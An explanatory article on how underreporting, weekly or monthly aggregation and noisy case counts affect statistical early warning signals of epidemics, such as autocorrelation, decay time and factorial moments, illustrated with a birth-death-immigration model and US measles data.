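# How underreporting, aggregation and noisy case counts limit early warning of epidemics

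## Epidemic thresholds, slowing down and case reports

Travellers or animals repeatedly bring some infectious diseases into a population, where a few people catch them before the spread dies out. If vaccination falls or the pathogen adapts, such a disease can slowly reach a point at which it spreads on its own. Warning indicators, also called early warning signals, are statistics of the case numbers, such as their variance, whose trend might reveal that this point is near before a large outbreak begins. Most of the early work on them concerned ecosystems and the climate. The indicators need no detailed model of the disease, which makes them attractive for a new pathogen whose infectious period and routes of spread nobody has measured well. However, the theory behind them assumes exact counts of infected people, which health agencies almost never have.

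### The reproduction number and the threshold

The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects in a population where nobody is immune. The effective reproduction number is the same average when some people are immune, and it determines whether a disease can spread. Measles spreads to many people per case in an unvaccinated population, but O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, describe how high vaccination keeps its effective number below 1, which breaks the chains of transmission early.

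The epidemic threshold is R0 = 1. Below it, one imported case leads on average to R0 further cases, those lead to R0² more, and so on. Counting the import, the average chain size is 1 + R0 + R0² + … = 1/(1−R0), which is two cases at R0 = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Every chain ends, so the disease persists only because new imports keep starting chains. Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017) call this pattern "stuttering chains" in *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*. At R0 = 1 the sum is infinite, and above 1 a single import can start an epidemic.

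Measles in the United States long followed this pattern. *Measles — United States, January 1, 2020–March 28, 2024* sorts 338 cases into 92 chains: 62 isolated cases, ten pairs and 20 outbreaks of three or more. The median outbreak had six cases and the largest had 86. The average chain had about 3.7 cases, so if each began with a single import, solving 1/(1−R) = 3.7 gives a reproduction number R of roughly 0.73. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* also uses the share of imported cases to estimate R, alongside the sizes of outbreaks and the number of generations they last. The estimate depends on reporting, because isolated cases are probably the easiest to overlook, and missing them makes the average chain look longer and the reproduction number higher than it is.

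Since then the country has moved towards the threshold and, by most signs, past it. Measles vaccination among kindergarten children fell from 95.2% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92.5% in 2024–2025, according to CDC (2026), the US public health agency. In May 2026 a letter in *The Lancet* estimated that the reproduction number had been above 1 on 285 of 376 days, according to CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026). On November 17 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's elimination status, which countries lose when one strain circulates for at least 12 months. ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) put the year's total at 5,412 cases, compared with a former annual average of about 180.

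Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026) point out in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* that a national reproduction number near 1 is usually an average over groups. Two equally weighted groups with reproduction numbers of 1.5 and 0.5 average exactly 1, even though infections in the first are growing fast. If transmission rises slowly, the disease can also stay almost undetectable for some time after R0 passes 1 and then surge. Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026) study this delay in simulations in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*. Because of the delay, an indicator that responds only after R0 passes 1 may still come before the outbreak.

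### Slowing down in a simple model

The simplest model of a disease below the epidemic threshold tracks only the number of people currently infected. Each infected person infects others at a rate λ (the transmission rate) and stops being infectious at a rate η (the removal rate). New infections also arrive from outside at a rate ν (the importation rate), regardless of how many people are already infected. This model is a birth-death-immigration process, with transmission as birth, removal as death and importation as immigration. The infectious period lasts 1/η on average, so each infected person infects an average of R0 = λ/η others.

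The average number infected, m, changes at the rate λm − ηm + ν. When gains and losses balance, that rate is zero and

m = ν/(η−λ).

This is the number of imports per infectious period, ν/η, multiplied by the average chain size, 1/(1−R0). The variance V has a similar balance. It shrinks at the rate 2(η−λ)V, because high and low numbers both drift back towards the average, and it grows at the rate (λ+η)m + ν, because infections, removals and imports happen at random moments. Setting the two equal gives

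V = νη/(η−λ)².

The last quantity is the decay time, 1/(η−λ), which measures how long a disturbance takes to fade. If a chance cluster lifts the number infected above its average, the expected excess shrinks in proportion to e^(−(η−λ)t), so about 37% of it remains after one decay time.

Suppose that one infection a week arrives from outside (η = 1 per week) and that people are infectious for a week on average (ν = 1 per week). At R0 = 0.5, the mean number of infected people is 2, the variance is 4 and the decay time is 2 weeks. At R0 = 0.9, the mean is 10, the variance is 100 and the decay time is 10 weeks. After four weeks, ten extra infections would have fallen to an average of 1.4 in the first case and 6.7 in the second.

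This ever slower return to normal is critical slowing down. As λ approaches η, the decay time grows without limit. Brett, Drake and Rohani explain this by the length of transmission chains. In this model, an import infects nobody with probability 1/(1+R0), which falls only from 67% to 53% as R0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Most imports still lead to few or no further infections. The average chain is five times as large because a few chains have become very long. These take many weeks to die out and push the numbers far above their average while they last.

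Slowing down occurs in a wide class of systems beyond this model. In these systems, small deviations from a stable equilibrium shrink at a rate that must pass through zero for the equilibrium to become unstable. O'Dea and colleagues therefore use this rate to measure distance to the epidemic threshold. In the model above, the rate is η−λ.

Rising variance does not, however, prove that R0 is nearing 1. *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (Looker, Rock and Dyson, 2026) shows that interactions between a system's variables can widen fluctuations and lengthen return times even when no loss of stability is approaching. This cannot happen in the model above, which has a single variable, but it can in the standard SIR model, which follows susceptible, infectious and recovered people separately. Looker and colleagues suggest that such growth may help to anticipate waves of infection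 that involve no threshold of the usual kind.

The birth-death-immigration process suits an emerging disease because it counts whole people, and it has an exact solution. The older theory treats the number infected as a large quantity with small, bell-shaped fluctuations. That works for a widespread disease on its way to elimination, but not for an emerging one, where only a handful of people are infected at a time. In the example at R0 = 0.5, nobody is infected about a quarter of the time, and a bell curve with the same mean and variance would give a 16% chance of a negative number of infected people.

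The simple model assumes that the supply of susceptible people never runs down and that transmission changes very slowly. Brett and colleagues tested the first assumption in their 2017 paper by simulating models in which people become temporarily immune or the population is small. Below the threshold, the indicators behaved much as in the simple model as long as the population was large, but they hardly moved in a population of 100 with immunity lasting 5 or 25 years.

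### Ten indicators

Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018) later assembled ten candidate indicators in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*. The table shows which way each should move as R0 rises towards 1 and gives its theoretical values in the worked example. These predictions all assume that infected people are counted perfectly once a week.

| Indicator | Meaning | Predicted direction | R0 = 0.5 | R0 = 0.9 |
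|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average count | Up | 2 | 10 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | Up | 4 | 100 |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by mean | Flat | 1 | 1 |
| Index of dispersion | Variance divided by mean | Up | 2 | 10 |
| Skewness | Lopsidedness towards high counts | Up | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Kurtosis | Weight of extreme counts | Up | 6.25 | 8.41 |
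| Autocovariance | How far successive counts deviate together | Up | 2.4 | 90 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Correlation between each count and the one before it | Up | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Decay time | Time for a chance deviation to fade, computed from the autocorrelation | Up | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| First differenced variance | Change in the variance from one time step to the next | Up | 0.015 | 1.9 |

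The values in the last row depend on how fast R0 rises and are calculated for a steady rise from 0 to 1 over 20 years. The coefficient of variation stays flat because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean.

In *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission*, O’Dea and Drake (2018) ask why anyone would use the other nine statistics when the mean rises too, and they find no obvious advantage in the more elaborate ones if every case is counted. Even then, the mean has one weakness, because it depends on the importation rate. If imports double, the mean and the variance both double, though R0 has not changed. The index of dispersion, the autocorrelation and the decay time do not depend on the importation rate.

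### Measuring a trend

The values in the table are averages over an infinitely long series of counts at a fixed R0. A health agency has one finite series, and R0 may be changing while the series runs. Analysts usually handle this with a moving window. They compute an indicator, such as the variance, from a limited stretch of data, then move the stretch forward one step and compute it again, producing a time series of the indicator. In 2018, Brett and colleagues used windows of 69 time steps, centred on the date being assessed. A centred window needs counts from after that date, so it suits studies of past or simulated data. Live monitoring can use only counts up to the current date, as in the 52-week window used by O'Dea and Drake.

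Lengthening the window makes the estimates less erratic but mixes periods with different values of R0. As slowing down sets in, successive counts become more alike and each adds less information, so the same precision requires a longer window. At R0 = 0.9 in the example, 69 weeks of data cover only about seven decay times.

Kendall's tau then reduces the indicator's path to one number. Across all pairs of dates, it is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. Of the six pairs in the series 1, 3, 2, 4, five rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises. It ignores the size of each change and depends heavily on the start and end dates the analyst chooses. Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021) warn in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* that an indicator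 that climbs quickly and then falls back a little can have a zero or even negative tau.

A high tau can also occur by chance. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so an indicator drifts smoothly and can trend upwards for a long while even when the disease is stable. The analyst therefore has to know how often a stable disease would produce the same trend. Simulation studies assess this with the AUC, or "area under the curve". Researchers simulate many outbreaks in which R0 rises towards 1 and many in which it stays constant, and compute tau for each. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen emerging outbreak has a higher tau than a randomly chosen stable one. Suppose three emerging outbreaks score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and three stable ones score 0.3, 0 and −0.2. The emerging outbreak has the higher score in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 0.89.

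An AUC of 0.5 means the trend carries no information. A value near 0 means the indicator reliably falls before emergence, which is as useful as a value near 1, but only if the analyst knows beforehand to expect a fall.

An AUC always depends on the stable outbreaks used for comparison. Brett and colleagues used stable outbreaks with an R0 of 0, meaning no transmission between people, which they acknowledge makes the task easy when reporting is perfect. They repeated the work with a constant R0 of 0.5 and found no qualitative difference. Southall and colleagues describe a harder test, in which the comparison series also changes but is not approaching a threshold, such as when case numbers grow because reporting improves.

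*Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* describes a laboratory experiment on the water flea *Daphnia magna* and its parasite *Ordospora colligata*. Researchers warmed some populations until the parasite became epidemic and kept control populations at a temperature that prevented this. Warning signals appeared nearly as often in the controls as in the warmed populations. Without the controls, many of the signals in the warmed populations would have looked like successful predictions.

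### From an infection to a published count

All the theory so far concerns snapshots, meaning the number of people infected at one moment. Snapshots of real populations are rare, though Southall and colleagues mention that they can come from closed settings such as hospitals and from surveys that test a sample of the population. Health agencies normally have case reports instead, which give the number of cases notified during a period. Someone who is infectious for two weeks appears in two weekly snapshots but only one case report. Someone who is ill from Tuesday to Friday is missed by snapshots taken on Sundays but still counts as a case that week.

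Modelers usually treat a case report as a count of removals. O'Dea and Drake explain that a health worker who diagnoses an infection also tells the patient to avoid other people, so transmission ends at roughly the time of diagnosis. Even a perfect record of removals is not enough to work out how many people are infected at a given moment, because the time from infection to symptoms varies from person to person.

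Case records always have flaws. Suppose an American child catches measles from a cousin who has returned from abroad. Symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear. If the parents then keep the child at home, no one will report the case. If they go to a doctor, the doctor may mistake the rash for another illness and leave the case out of the measles count. The count can also be too high, because a doctor may mistake a different rash for measles or a clerk may enter a case twice.

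Suppose the doctor suspects measles and sends a sample to a laboratory. *Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States During the Postelimination Era* describes the next steps. Clinicians and laboratories report the case, local and state health departments investigate it, classify it by a standard definition and link it to related cases, and the report goes on to CDC. The investigators also check the child's contacts and may find a sister with a mild infection whom nobody would otherwise have tested, so detecting one case tends to lead to others being recorded.

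Under the rules on its measles page in August 2026, CDC publishes confirmed but not probable cases, and only those that states have reported by noon on Thursday. If the child's confirmation arrives on Friday, January 16, the case misses that week's cut-off and has to wait for the next one, on January 22. CDC assigns the case to the week in which the rash began, and since that week started on December 28, the case counts toward the total for 2025. The count for the week ending January 3 therefore rises 19 days after that week is over, and CDC labels its recent figures preliminary because of such changes. The weekly total doesn't show on which day the child's rash appeared or who infected whom.

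A published series like this differs from the snapshots of the theory partly because of underreporting and aggregation. The reporting probability, ρ, is the chance that a true case appears in the reports. For measles in the United States, Brett and colleagues cite estimates of around 45%. Aggregation is the summing of cases over a period T, such as a week or a month, which hides every rise and fall within the period.

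The third problem is noise in the counts. The share of cases reported may vary widely from one period to the next, such as when clinics close for holidays or contact tracers uncover a cluster. The reporting dispersion, φ, measures this variation, with a small φ meaning that the share varies widely. Reporting delays cause cases to be counted in the wrong period, and misdiagnosis adds cases of other diseases. With enough noise, a week's published count can exceed the true number of cases even when most cases go unreported.

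## What missed cases do to each warning indicator in theory

Of these problems, underreporting is the easiest to treat mathematically, because in its simplest form each case is reported independently with the same probability. O'Dea and Drake derived how this affects the warning indicators, then did the same for noisier reporting. They kept the birth-death-immigration process and added a count of the people removed during each period and a rule that converts this count into reported cases. Their formulas closely matched simulations of 20 parameter combinations, each run 100,000 times.

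### From people infected to people removed

Each infected person leaves the infectious group at the rate η, and ν/(η−λ) people are infected on average. The mean number of removals in a period of length T is therefore ηTν/(η−λ). In the earlier example, with weekly counts (η = ν = 1 per week, T = 1 week), the mean is 2 cases a week at R0 = 0.5 and 10 at R0 = 0.9.

The other results follow from how removals cluster in time. A removal is a sign that a chain of transmission may be under way, so more removals are likely soon afterwards. In this model, the rate of removals a time s after a removal is the usual rate multiplied by 1 + (λ/ν)e^(−(η−λ)s). The excess fades over the decay time, 1/(η−λ), exactly as an excess in the number infected does.

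Averaging this factor over all pairs of moments within one period gives the normalised second factorial moment, F. If n is the number of cases, F is the average of n(n−1) divided by the square of the average of n. The product n(n−1) is the number of ordered pairs among n cases, so F compares the number of pairs with what unrelated cases would produce. For unrelated cases F = 1. With h = (η−λ)T/2,

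F = 1 + (λ/(νh)) · (1 − (1−e^(−2h))/(2h)).

Averaging over pairs with one moment in each of two neighbouring periods gives the bilinear moment, g. This is the average product of two successive counts, divided by the square of the average count:

g = 1 + (λ/(νh²)) · sinh²(h) · e^(−(η−λ)T).

In the example, F rises from 1.43 to 1.87 as R0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and g rises from 1.31 to 1.82. These figures, and those below for the same example, are calculated from O'Dea and Drake's equations.

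Case reports are less correlated from week to week than snapshots, even if every removal is counted. The lag-1 autocorrelation of weekly removals is 0.33 at R0 = 0.5 and 0.84 at R0 = 0.9, compared with 0.61 and 0.90 for weekly snapshots. Southall and colleagues explain that one week's new cases depend on the previous week's only indirectly, through the number of people infected.

### One coin toss per case

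Under binomial reporting, each case is reported with probability ρ, independently of every other case, so reports can never outnumber cases. O'Dea and Drake consider this model reasonable when each report is based on a test that rarely gives false positives.

Both cases in a pair are reported with probability ρ². Four cases form 12 ordered pairs, for example, and at ρ = 0.5 an average of three pairs remain. Underreporting multiplies both the average number of pairs and the square of the average count by ρ², so F stays the same. The bilinear moment g is unaffected for the same reason. Particle physicists use this rule to correct for detectors that miss some particles, as Bzdak, Holzmann and Koch (2016) describe in *Multiplicity dependent and non-binomial efficiency corrections for particle number cumulants*.

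Writing m for the mean reported count, the formulas for the reports are

m = ρηTν/(η−λ),

variance = m + m²(F−1),

lag-1 autocorrelation = m²(g−1)/variance.

The reporting probability ρ enters only through m. In the variance, m is the scatter that even unrelated cases would show, and m²(F−1) is the extra scatter from clusters of transmission. When ρ falls, the second term shrinks faster than the first, so the reports increasingly resemble unrelated cases and the autocorrelation drops.

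At R0 = 0.9, the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.84 with full reporting, 0.76 when half the cases are reported and 0.44 when a tenth are. A fully reported disease with an R0 of 0.6 would also have an autocorrelation of 0.44. An analyst who measured 0.44 and assumed full reporting would therefore think the disease was much further from the threshold than it is.

The table gives the values for the example at both levels of transmission. The last two columns show whether each indicator changes when only the reporting probability changes and when only the importation rate changes.

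| Indicator | All cases reported, R0 = 0.5 → 0.9 | 10% reported, R0 = 0.5 → 0.9 | Changes with ρ? | Changes with imports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 → 10 | 0.2 → 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Variance | 3.7 → 97 | 0.22 → 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Index of dispersion | 1.9 → 9.7 | 1.1 → 1.9 | Yes | No |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.96 → 0.99 | 2.3 → 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Skewness | 1.4 → 1.9 | 2.5 → 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
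| Autocovariance | 1.2 → 82 | 0.012 → 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.33 → 0.84 | 0.06 → 0.44 | Yes | No |
| Decay time, from several lags | 2 → 10 weeks | 2 → 10 weeks | No | No |
| Normalised second factorial moment | 1.43 → 1.87 | 1.43 → 1.87 | No | Yes |

Most indicators still rise towards the threshold when reporting is poor, as long as ρ stays constant. The mean, for example, rises fivefold in both columns. But a change in ρ can also raise indicators when transmission is constant. If ρ increases from 10% to 50% while R0 stays at 0.9, the autocorrelation rises from 0.44 to 0.76 and the variance from 1.9 to 27.

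With full reporting, the coefficient of variation is nearly flat and the skewness rises, but with 10% reporting both fall. Brett and colleagues gave a rough explanation in 2018. When reports are scarce, most of their randomness comes from the reporting itself, and the counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. Both statistics then equal one divided by the square root of the mean, so they fall as the mean rises. An agency that doesn't know its reporting probability therefore can't say in advance which direction of change in these statistics would be a warning.

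### Dividing by the reporting probability

If an agency knows that it sees 40% of cases, it can restore the mean by dividing every count by 0.4. This multiplies all the counts by the same factor, so it doesn't change the correlations between them.

Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, demonstrate the problem in a simpler model, in which each period's cases follow a Poisson distribution whose mean is a constant plus the reproduction number times the previous period's cases. Fitting this model to underreported counts underestimates the reproduction number. By their formula, a true value of 0.8 would be estimated as about 0.52 if 40% of cases were reported. In a simulated series, dividing the counts by the true reporting probability did not recover the true value. Mild underreporting can also inflate the estimated number of imports, because cases whose source went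 unreported look like imports.

*A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models to underreported disease surveillance counts* (Bracher and Held, 2020) uses a model in which infections can also influence later periods directly. Bracher and Held also found that ignoring underreporting makes the estimated reproduction number too low, and they did not expect scaling up the counts to correct this. In their analysis, however, the estimated number of imports is always too low. Slater and Bebeziqi attribute the difference to their own joint treatment of imports and the reproduction number. Bracher and Held add that the reporting probability generally can't be estimated from the counts alone, because a fully reported disease with different parameters can produce the same mean, variance and autocorrelations. Slater and Bebeziqi show that their simplest model is an exception,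 although estimates computed directly from the mean, variance and autocorrelation can be implausible in fairly small samples.

In O'Dea and Drake's model, estimating the reporting probability requires outside knowledge of the infectious period. For example, one disease might have a one-week infectious period, R0 = 0.9, one import a week and 50% reporting, while another has a half-week infectious period, R0 = 0.95, about 2.1 imports a week and 12% reporting. The model's formulas give both diseases the same distribution of weekly reports and the same correlations between weeks, so neither can be used to tell 50% reporting from 12%.

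### Why the decay time survives

The two diseases in that comparison also share a decay time of ten weeks, which can be calculated from the reports whatever ρ is. At R0 = 0.9 with full reporting, the autocorrelation for counts one, two and three weeks apart is 0.84, 0.76 and 0.69. At 10% reporting, it is 0.44, 0.39 and 0.36. In both sets, each value is about 90.5% of the one before. That ratio is e^(−(η−λ)T), so the decay time, 1/(η−λ), is ten weeks in both cases.

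Bracher and Held found the same pattern in their own model. Binomial underreporting multiplies the autocorrelation at every lag by a single factor, which they write as

1 − (1−ρ) · mean/variance,

where the mean and variance are those of the reports. In the example, at 10% reporting, this factor is 0.52 at R0 = 0.9 but only 0.17 at R0 = 0.5. Underreporting therefore damps the correlations most when the disease is far from the threshold, where the cases are already close to unrelated.

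Decay time depends on ρ only under some methods of calculation. Brett and colleagues' 2018 list of ten indicators includes one such method, which uses the lag-1 autocorrelation alone and divides −T by its natural logarithm. This works for snapshots, whose autocorrelation starts at 1 and falls exponentially. The autocorrelation of case reports has an immediate drop between lag 0 and lag 1, so the formula makes recovery look faster than it is. At R0 = 0.9, where the true decay time is ten weeks, the formula gives 5.7 weeks with full reporting and 1.2 weeks with 10% reporting.

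O'Dea and colleagues estimated the second kind. They calculated the autocorrelation at many lags, left out lag 0, and fitted an exponential curve with a free constant for its starting height. The constant absorbs the initial drop, so the estimated decay time depends only on how steeply the curve falls. They tested this on simulated series of 1,040 weekly reports (20 years) at R0 = 0.9. The estimates did not clearly become less accurate as ρ fell, but fewer series contained enough information to give any estimate.

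That loss is expected, given how small the correlations are. An autocorrelation estimated from 52 independent weekly counts has a standard error of about 0.14. At R0 = 0.5 and 10% reporting, the true lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.06 and the lag-2 autocorrelation is 0.03, so a year of data would give almost no information about how fast they decay. In theory, ρ does not bias the decay time, but low reporting still makes it harder to measure.

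An agency that did obtain a good estimate would know η−λ, the distance to the threshold as a rate. To convert this rate into a reproduction number, it would again need the infectious period, since R0 = 1 − (infectious period)/(decay time). With a decay time of ten weeks, R0 is 0.9 if people are infectious for one week and 0.8 if they are infectious for two.

O'Dea and Drake find a similar division in the power spectrum, which shows how strong the slow and fast oscillations in a series are. The strength of each oscillation depends on ρ, but how strength falls off from slow to fast oscillations could serve as an indicator.

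### The factorial moment and its weakness

The factorial moment is also independent of ρ, and it is easier to calculate than the decay time because it needs no curve fitting. O'Dea and Drake therefore used it in their simulations of changing reporting, where estimates from single series were extremely variable.

More imports lower F but don't affect the decay time. The excess of F above 1 is proportional to 1/ν, because with more imports, more separate chains run at once and a smaller share of all pairs of cases belongs to the same chain. If R0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while imports go from one to two a week, F moves only from 1.43 to 1.44, so the extra imports hide almost all of the approach to the threshold. The mean would rise tenfold over the same period, so an analyst watching both would at least notice that something had changed.

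### When the reported share swings

Binomial reporting assumes that ρ is the same every week and that nobody enters the count by mistake. To relax both assumptions, O’Dea and Drake turn to the negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for case reports. If n cases occur in a week, the number of reports has mean ρn and variance

ρn + (ρn)²/φ,

where φ is the reporting dispersion.

One can picture this as two steps. First, each week gets a random multiplier with an average of 1. Its standard deviation is 1/√φ, which is 10% of the average for φ = 100, 100% for φ = 1 and ten times the average for φ = 0.01. Second, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean ρn times the multiplier. Brett and colleagues give an extreme example with ten true cases, ρ = 0.1 and φ = 0.01. The mean number of reports is then 1, but 95.5% of such weeks have none, and the variance is 101.

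Even when φ is so large that the multiplier stays at 1, reports are still drawn from a Poisson distribution rather than a binomial one, so one case can produce several reports. With ρ = 1 and a single true case, binomial reporting always gives one report, while Poisson reporting gives none 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

This has a large effect on the factorial moment, since duplicate reports of one case form pairs that have nothing to do with transmission. Under negative binomial reporting it becomes

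(1 + 1/φ) · (F + 1/n̄),

where n̄ is the mean number of true cases. The reporting probability still cancels, and O’Dea and Drake therefore count the factorial moment as a good indicator under both rules. But they also ask that a good indicator respond to the gap between transmission and removal, and in the example this one barely does. For large φ it is 1.93 at R0 = 0.5 and 1.97 at R0 = 0.9. It does not even rise steadily: it starts at 2.00 when R0 = 0, dips to 1.93 about halfway and returns to 2.00 near the threshold.

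This is because F + 1/n̄ equals 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the true cases. As R0 rises, that coefficient stays constant for the number infected, as Brett and colleagues showed in 2017, and nearly constant for weekly removals in the example. F rises because cases cluster more, but 1/n̄ falls by almost the same amount because there are more cases.

The next table compares the two rules at 50% reporting.

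| Reporting rule | Lag-1 autocorrelation, R0 = 0.5 → 0.9 | Factorial moment, R0 = 0.5 → 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0.22 → 0.76 | 1.43 → 1.87 |
| Negative binomial, φ = 100 | 0.16 → 0.68 | 1.95 → 1.99 |
| Negative binomial, φ = 1 | 0.08 → 0.26 | 3.85 → 3.94 |
| Negative binomial, φ = 0.01 | 0.002 → 0.004 | 195 → 199 |

A small change in how steady reporting is can raise the factorial moment more than a large change in transmission. If φ drops from 100 to 25, the multiplier's spread grows from 10% to 20%, and at R0 = 0.5 the factorial moment rises from 1.95 to 2.00. It rises less when R0 goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and φ stays at 100.

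But this near-flat response depends on the reporting period. With four-week counts, n̄ is four times as large and 1/n̄ matters less, so for large φ the factorial moment rises from 1.41 to 1.82. The near-flat response also depends on the duplicate or false reports that the Poisson step allows. If instead each case can appear only once, and the reported share varies from week to week by 10% of its average, the factorial moment is 1.01 times F and rises from 1.44 to 1.89. For this indicator, a clean list of confirmed cases with a somewhat unsteady reporting rate is much better than one with duplicates and misdiagnoses.

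The decay time also keeps its theoretical value under negative binomial reporting, because the noise lowers the autocorrelation by the same proportion at every lag. At φ = 0.01, however, the decay time is impractical to estimate. The lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.004, and its standard error would shrink to that size only after more than a thousand years of weekly counts.

### Errors that last longer than a week

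The proof that missed cases don't change the decay time depends on assumptions about reporting errors. O'Dea and Drake write the reports as ρn + e, where e is that week's reporting error. They assume that e averages zero whatever the number of cases, and that it is independent of the errors and case numbers in neighbouring weeks. All the terms containing an error therefore average zero when the reports of two different weeks are multiplied. This leaves ρ² times the average product of the true counts, and ρ² cancels out of the decay time.

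In their discussion, they say that the decay time should carry over to many kinds of reporting in which expected reports are proportional to true cases, but proportionality alone does not guarantee this. For example, a disease that never passes between people might cause ten imported cases a week, half of them reported on average. The weekly multiplier might have a spread of 50% and deviations with a decay time of 26 weeks, as could happen if a health department lost staff and took months to replace them. Expected reports would still be proportional to cases. The true counts in different weeks would be unrelated, but the autocorrelation of the reports would be about 0.42 at lag 1 and would fade with a decay time of 26 weeks. Someone who knew that the infectious period was one week would then calculate an R0 of 0.96, although the true R0 is 0.

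A similar result holds for disturbances that drive a system, rather than errors in observing it. *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* (2025) studies "red" noise, in which each disturbance resembles the one before. The variance grows without limit when the system loses stability, but it grows in much the same way when the disturbances just last longer. If they become shorter-lived as the system approaches its threshold, this can weaken the warning. For an infectious disease, a comparable disturbance might be a travel season that brings in more imported cases for several months.

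Reporting delays are less harmful to the decay time, as long as their pattern stays the same. If each case independently enters the count up to three weeks late, correlations between nearby weeks change, but correlations between weeks more than three weeks apart still fade at the rate η−λ. An analyst could therefore leave out the shortest lags when estimating the decay time.

The other half of the condition fails when the reported share depends on the number of cases. Doctors may test more people after hearing of an outbreak, or a laboratory may fall behind in a busy week. Bzdak and colleagues analysed the equivalent problem in particle detectors, whose efficiency changes with the number of particles arriving, and found that the simple relation between true and observed factorial moments no longer holds. With ten unrelated imported cases a week and a reporting probability that averages 50%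 and rises by two percentage points with each additional case, their formula gives a factorial moment of 1.09 instead of 1. A fully reported disease with R0 = 0.9 and ten imports a week would produce the same value. If the reporting probability instead falls by two points per case, the factorial moment is 0.94, which is lower than any value the transmission model can produce.

All of these calculations use one reporting probability for the whole population. In 2021, Southall and colleagues noted that nobody had investigated how the indicators perform when reporting is worse in some demographic groups, or when age affects how severe the disease is and therefore which cases get noticed. The equations suggest that the effect could be large. Suppose two separate groups each have one imported case a week, with R0 = 0.5 in the first and R0 = 0.9 in the second. If half of the cases in both groups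 are reported, the first two lags of the combined series give a decay time of 9.5 weeks, close to the second group's ten weeks. If reporting is 90% in the first group and 10% in the second, the same calculation gives 3.3 weeks, because the second group, which is nearer the threshold, contributes too few reports to show how slowly its outbreaks fade.

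## Counting cases by the week or the month

The calculations so far used weekly totals for a disease with a one-week infectious period. Many infections last longer, and some agencies count cases by the month. The infectious period and the counting period both affect the warning indicators, even when every case is counted.

Weekly and monthly totals flatten short rises and falls in cases more than long ones. If clinics close at weekends, daily counts have a seven-day cycle, which disappears from weekly totals. In 30-day totals, a wave with 60 days between peaks keeps about 64% of its relative height, and a yearly seasonal cycle keeps 99%. The same aggregation that removes the weekend effect also flattens short clusters of transmission.

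A longer period also puts more cases in each count. For a disease with R0 = 0.9, a 30-day infectious period, one imported case a week and 5% of cases reported, weekly counts average 0.5 reports, and about six in ten are zero. Counts over 30 days average 2.1 reports, and only about one in six is zero.

The drawback of longer reporting periods is that they yield fewer counts. Collecting 52 weekly counts takes a year, but collecting 52 totals of 30 days takes more than four years, and R0 may change a great deal in that time. The 69-count windows that Brett and colleagues used in 2018 covered 16 months of weekly reports but almost six years of monthly ones. In their simulations R0 rose from 0 to 1 over 20 years, so it rose by about 0.07 within a weekly window and 0.29 within a monthly one.

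Aggregation also delays alarms. A case doesn't appear in a total until its counting period ends, which adds an average of 3.5 days for weekly counts and 15 days for 30-day counts, on top of any reporting delay. Some epidemics move too fast for this. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, simulated a COVID-like disease in which control measures cut R0 from 4 to 0.5 over 100 days, enough time for only three 30-day totals.

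### Why the infectious period matters

In simulations by Brett and colleagues, the indicators based on correlation between neighbouring counts did worst when the counting period was shorter than the infectious period and reporting was low. They speculated that successive cases in a chain of transmission may then be less likely to fall into neighbouring reports.

The autocorrelation formula of O’Dea and Drake makes it possible to check. When the mean and the two moments are substituted into it, the importation rate cancels and

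lag-1 autocorrelation = kG/(1 + kA), where k = ρ · R0/(1−R0) · T/(infectious period).

A and G measure how much of the clustering lasts from one moment to another. A is the average over pairs of moments in the same period, and G is the average over pairs in neighbouring periods. With x = T/(decay time), A = 2(x − 1 + e^(−x))/x² and G = ((1 − e^(−x))/x)². Both are close to 1 when the period is much shorter than the decay time, so the result then depends mostly on k.

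For the disease above, the decay time is 300 days. Weekly counts give k = 0.05 × 9 × 7/30 = 0.105 and an autocorrelation of about 0.09. Thirty-day counts give k = 0.45 and an autocorrelation of about 0.28.

Chance scatter in the reports grows in proportion to the length of the reporting period, T, while the scatter from clusters of transmission grows almost as fast as T². Clustering therefore adds 10% to the chance scatter in weekly reports and 44% in 30-day reports. Halving the reporting probability has nearly the same effect on the autocorrelation as halving the period.

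The time between successive cases in a chain of transmission seems to matter much less. With full reporting, the weekly autocorrelation would be 0.67, even though the infectious period is more than four times as long as the counting period. In this model, a further removal is most likely right after the last one, because several people tend to be infected at the same time. The SIR model that Brett and colleagues simulated behaves the same way when few people are immune. Their explanation might apply better to a disease whose successive cases appear at regular intervals.

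The next table extends the calculation to longer periods. The last column shows the autocorrelation at 5% reporting divided by the standard error it would have if the counts were unrelated. That standard error is approximately one divided by the square root of the number of counts.

| Counting period | Average reports, 5% reporting | Autocorrelation, 5% reporting | Autocorrelation, full reporting | Counts in six years | Autocorrelation ÷ standard error, 5% reporting |
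|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 312 | 1.6 |
| 30 days | 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 73 | 2.4 |
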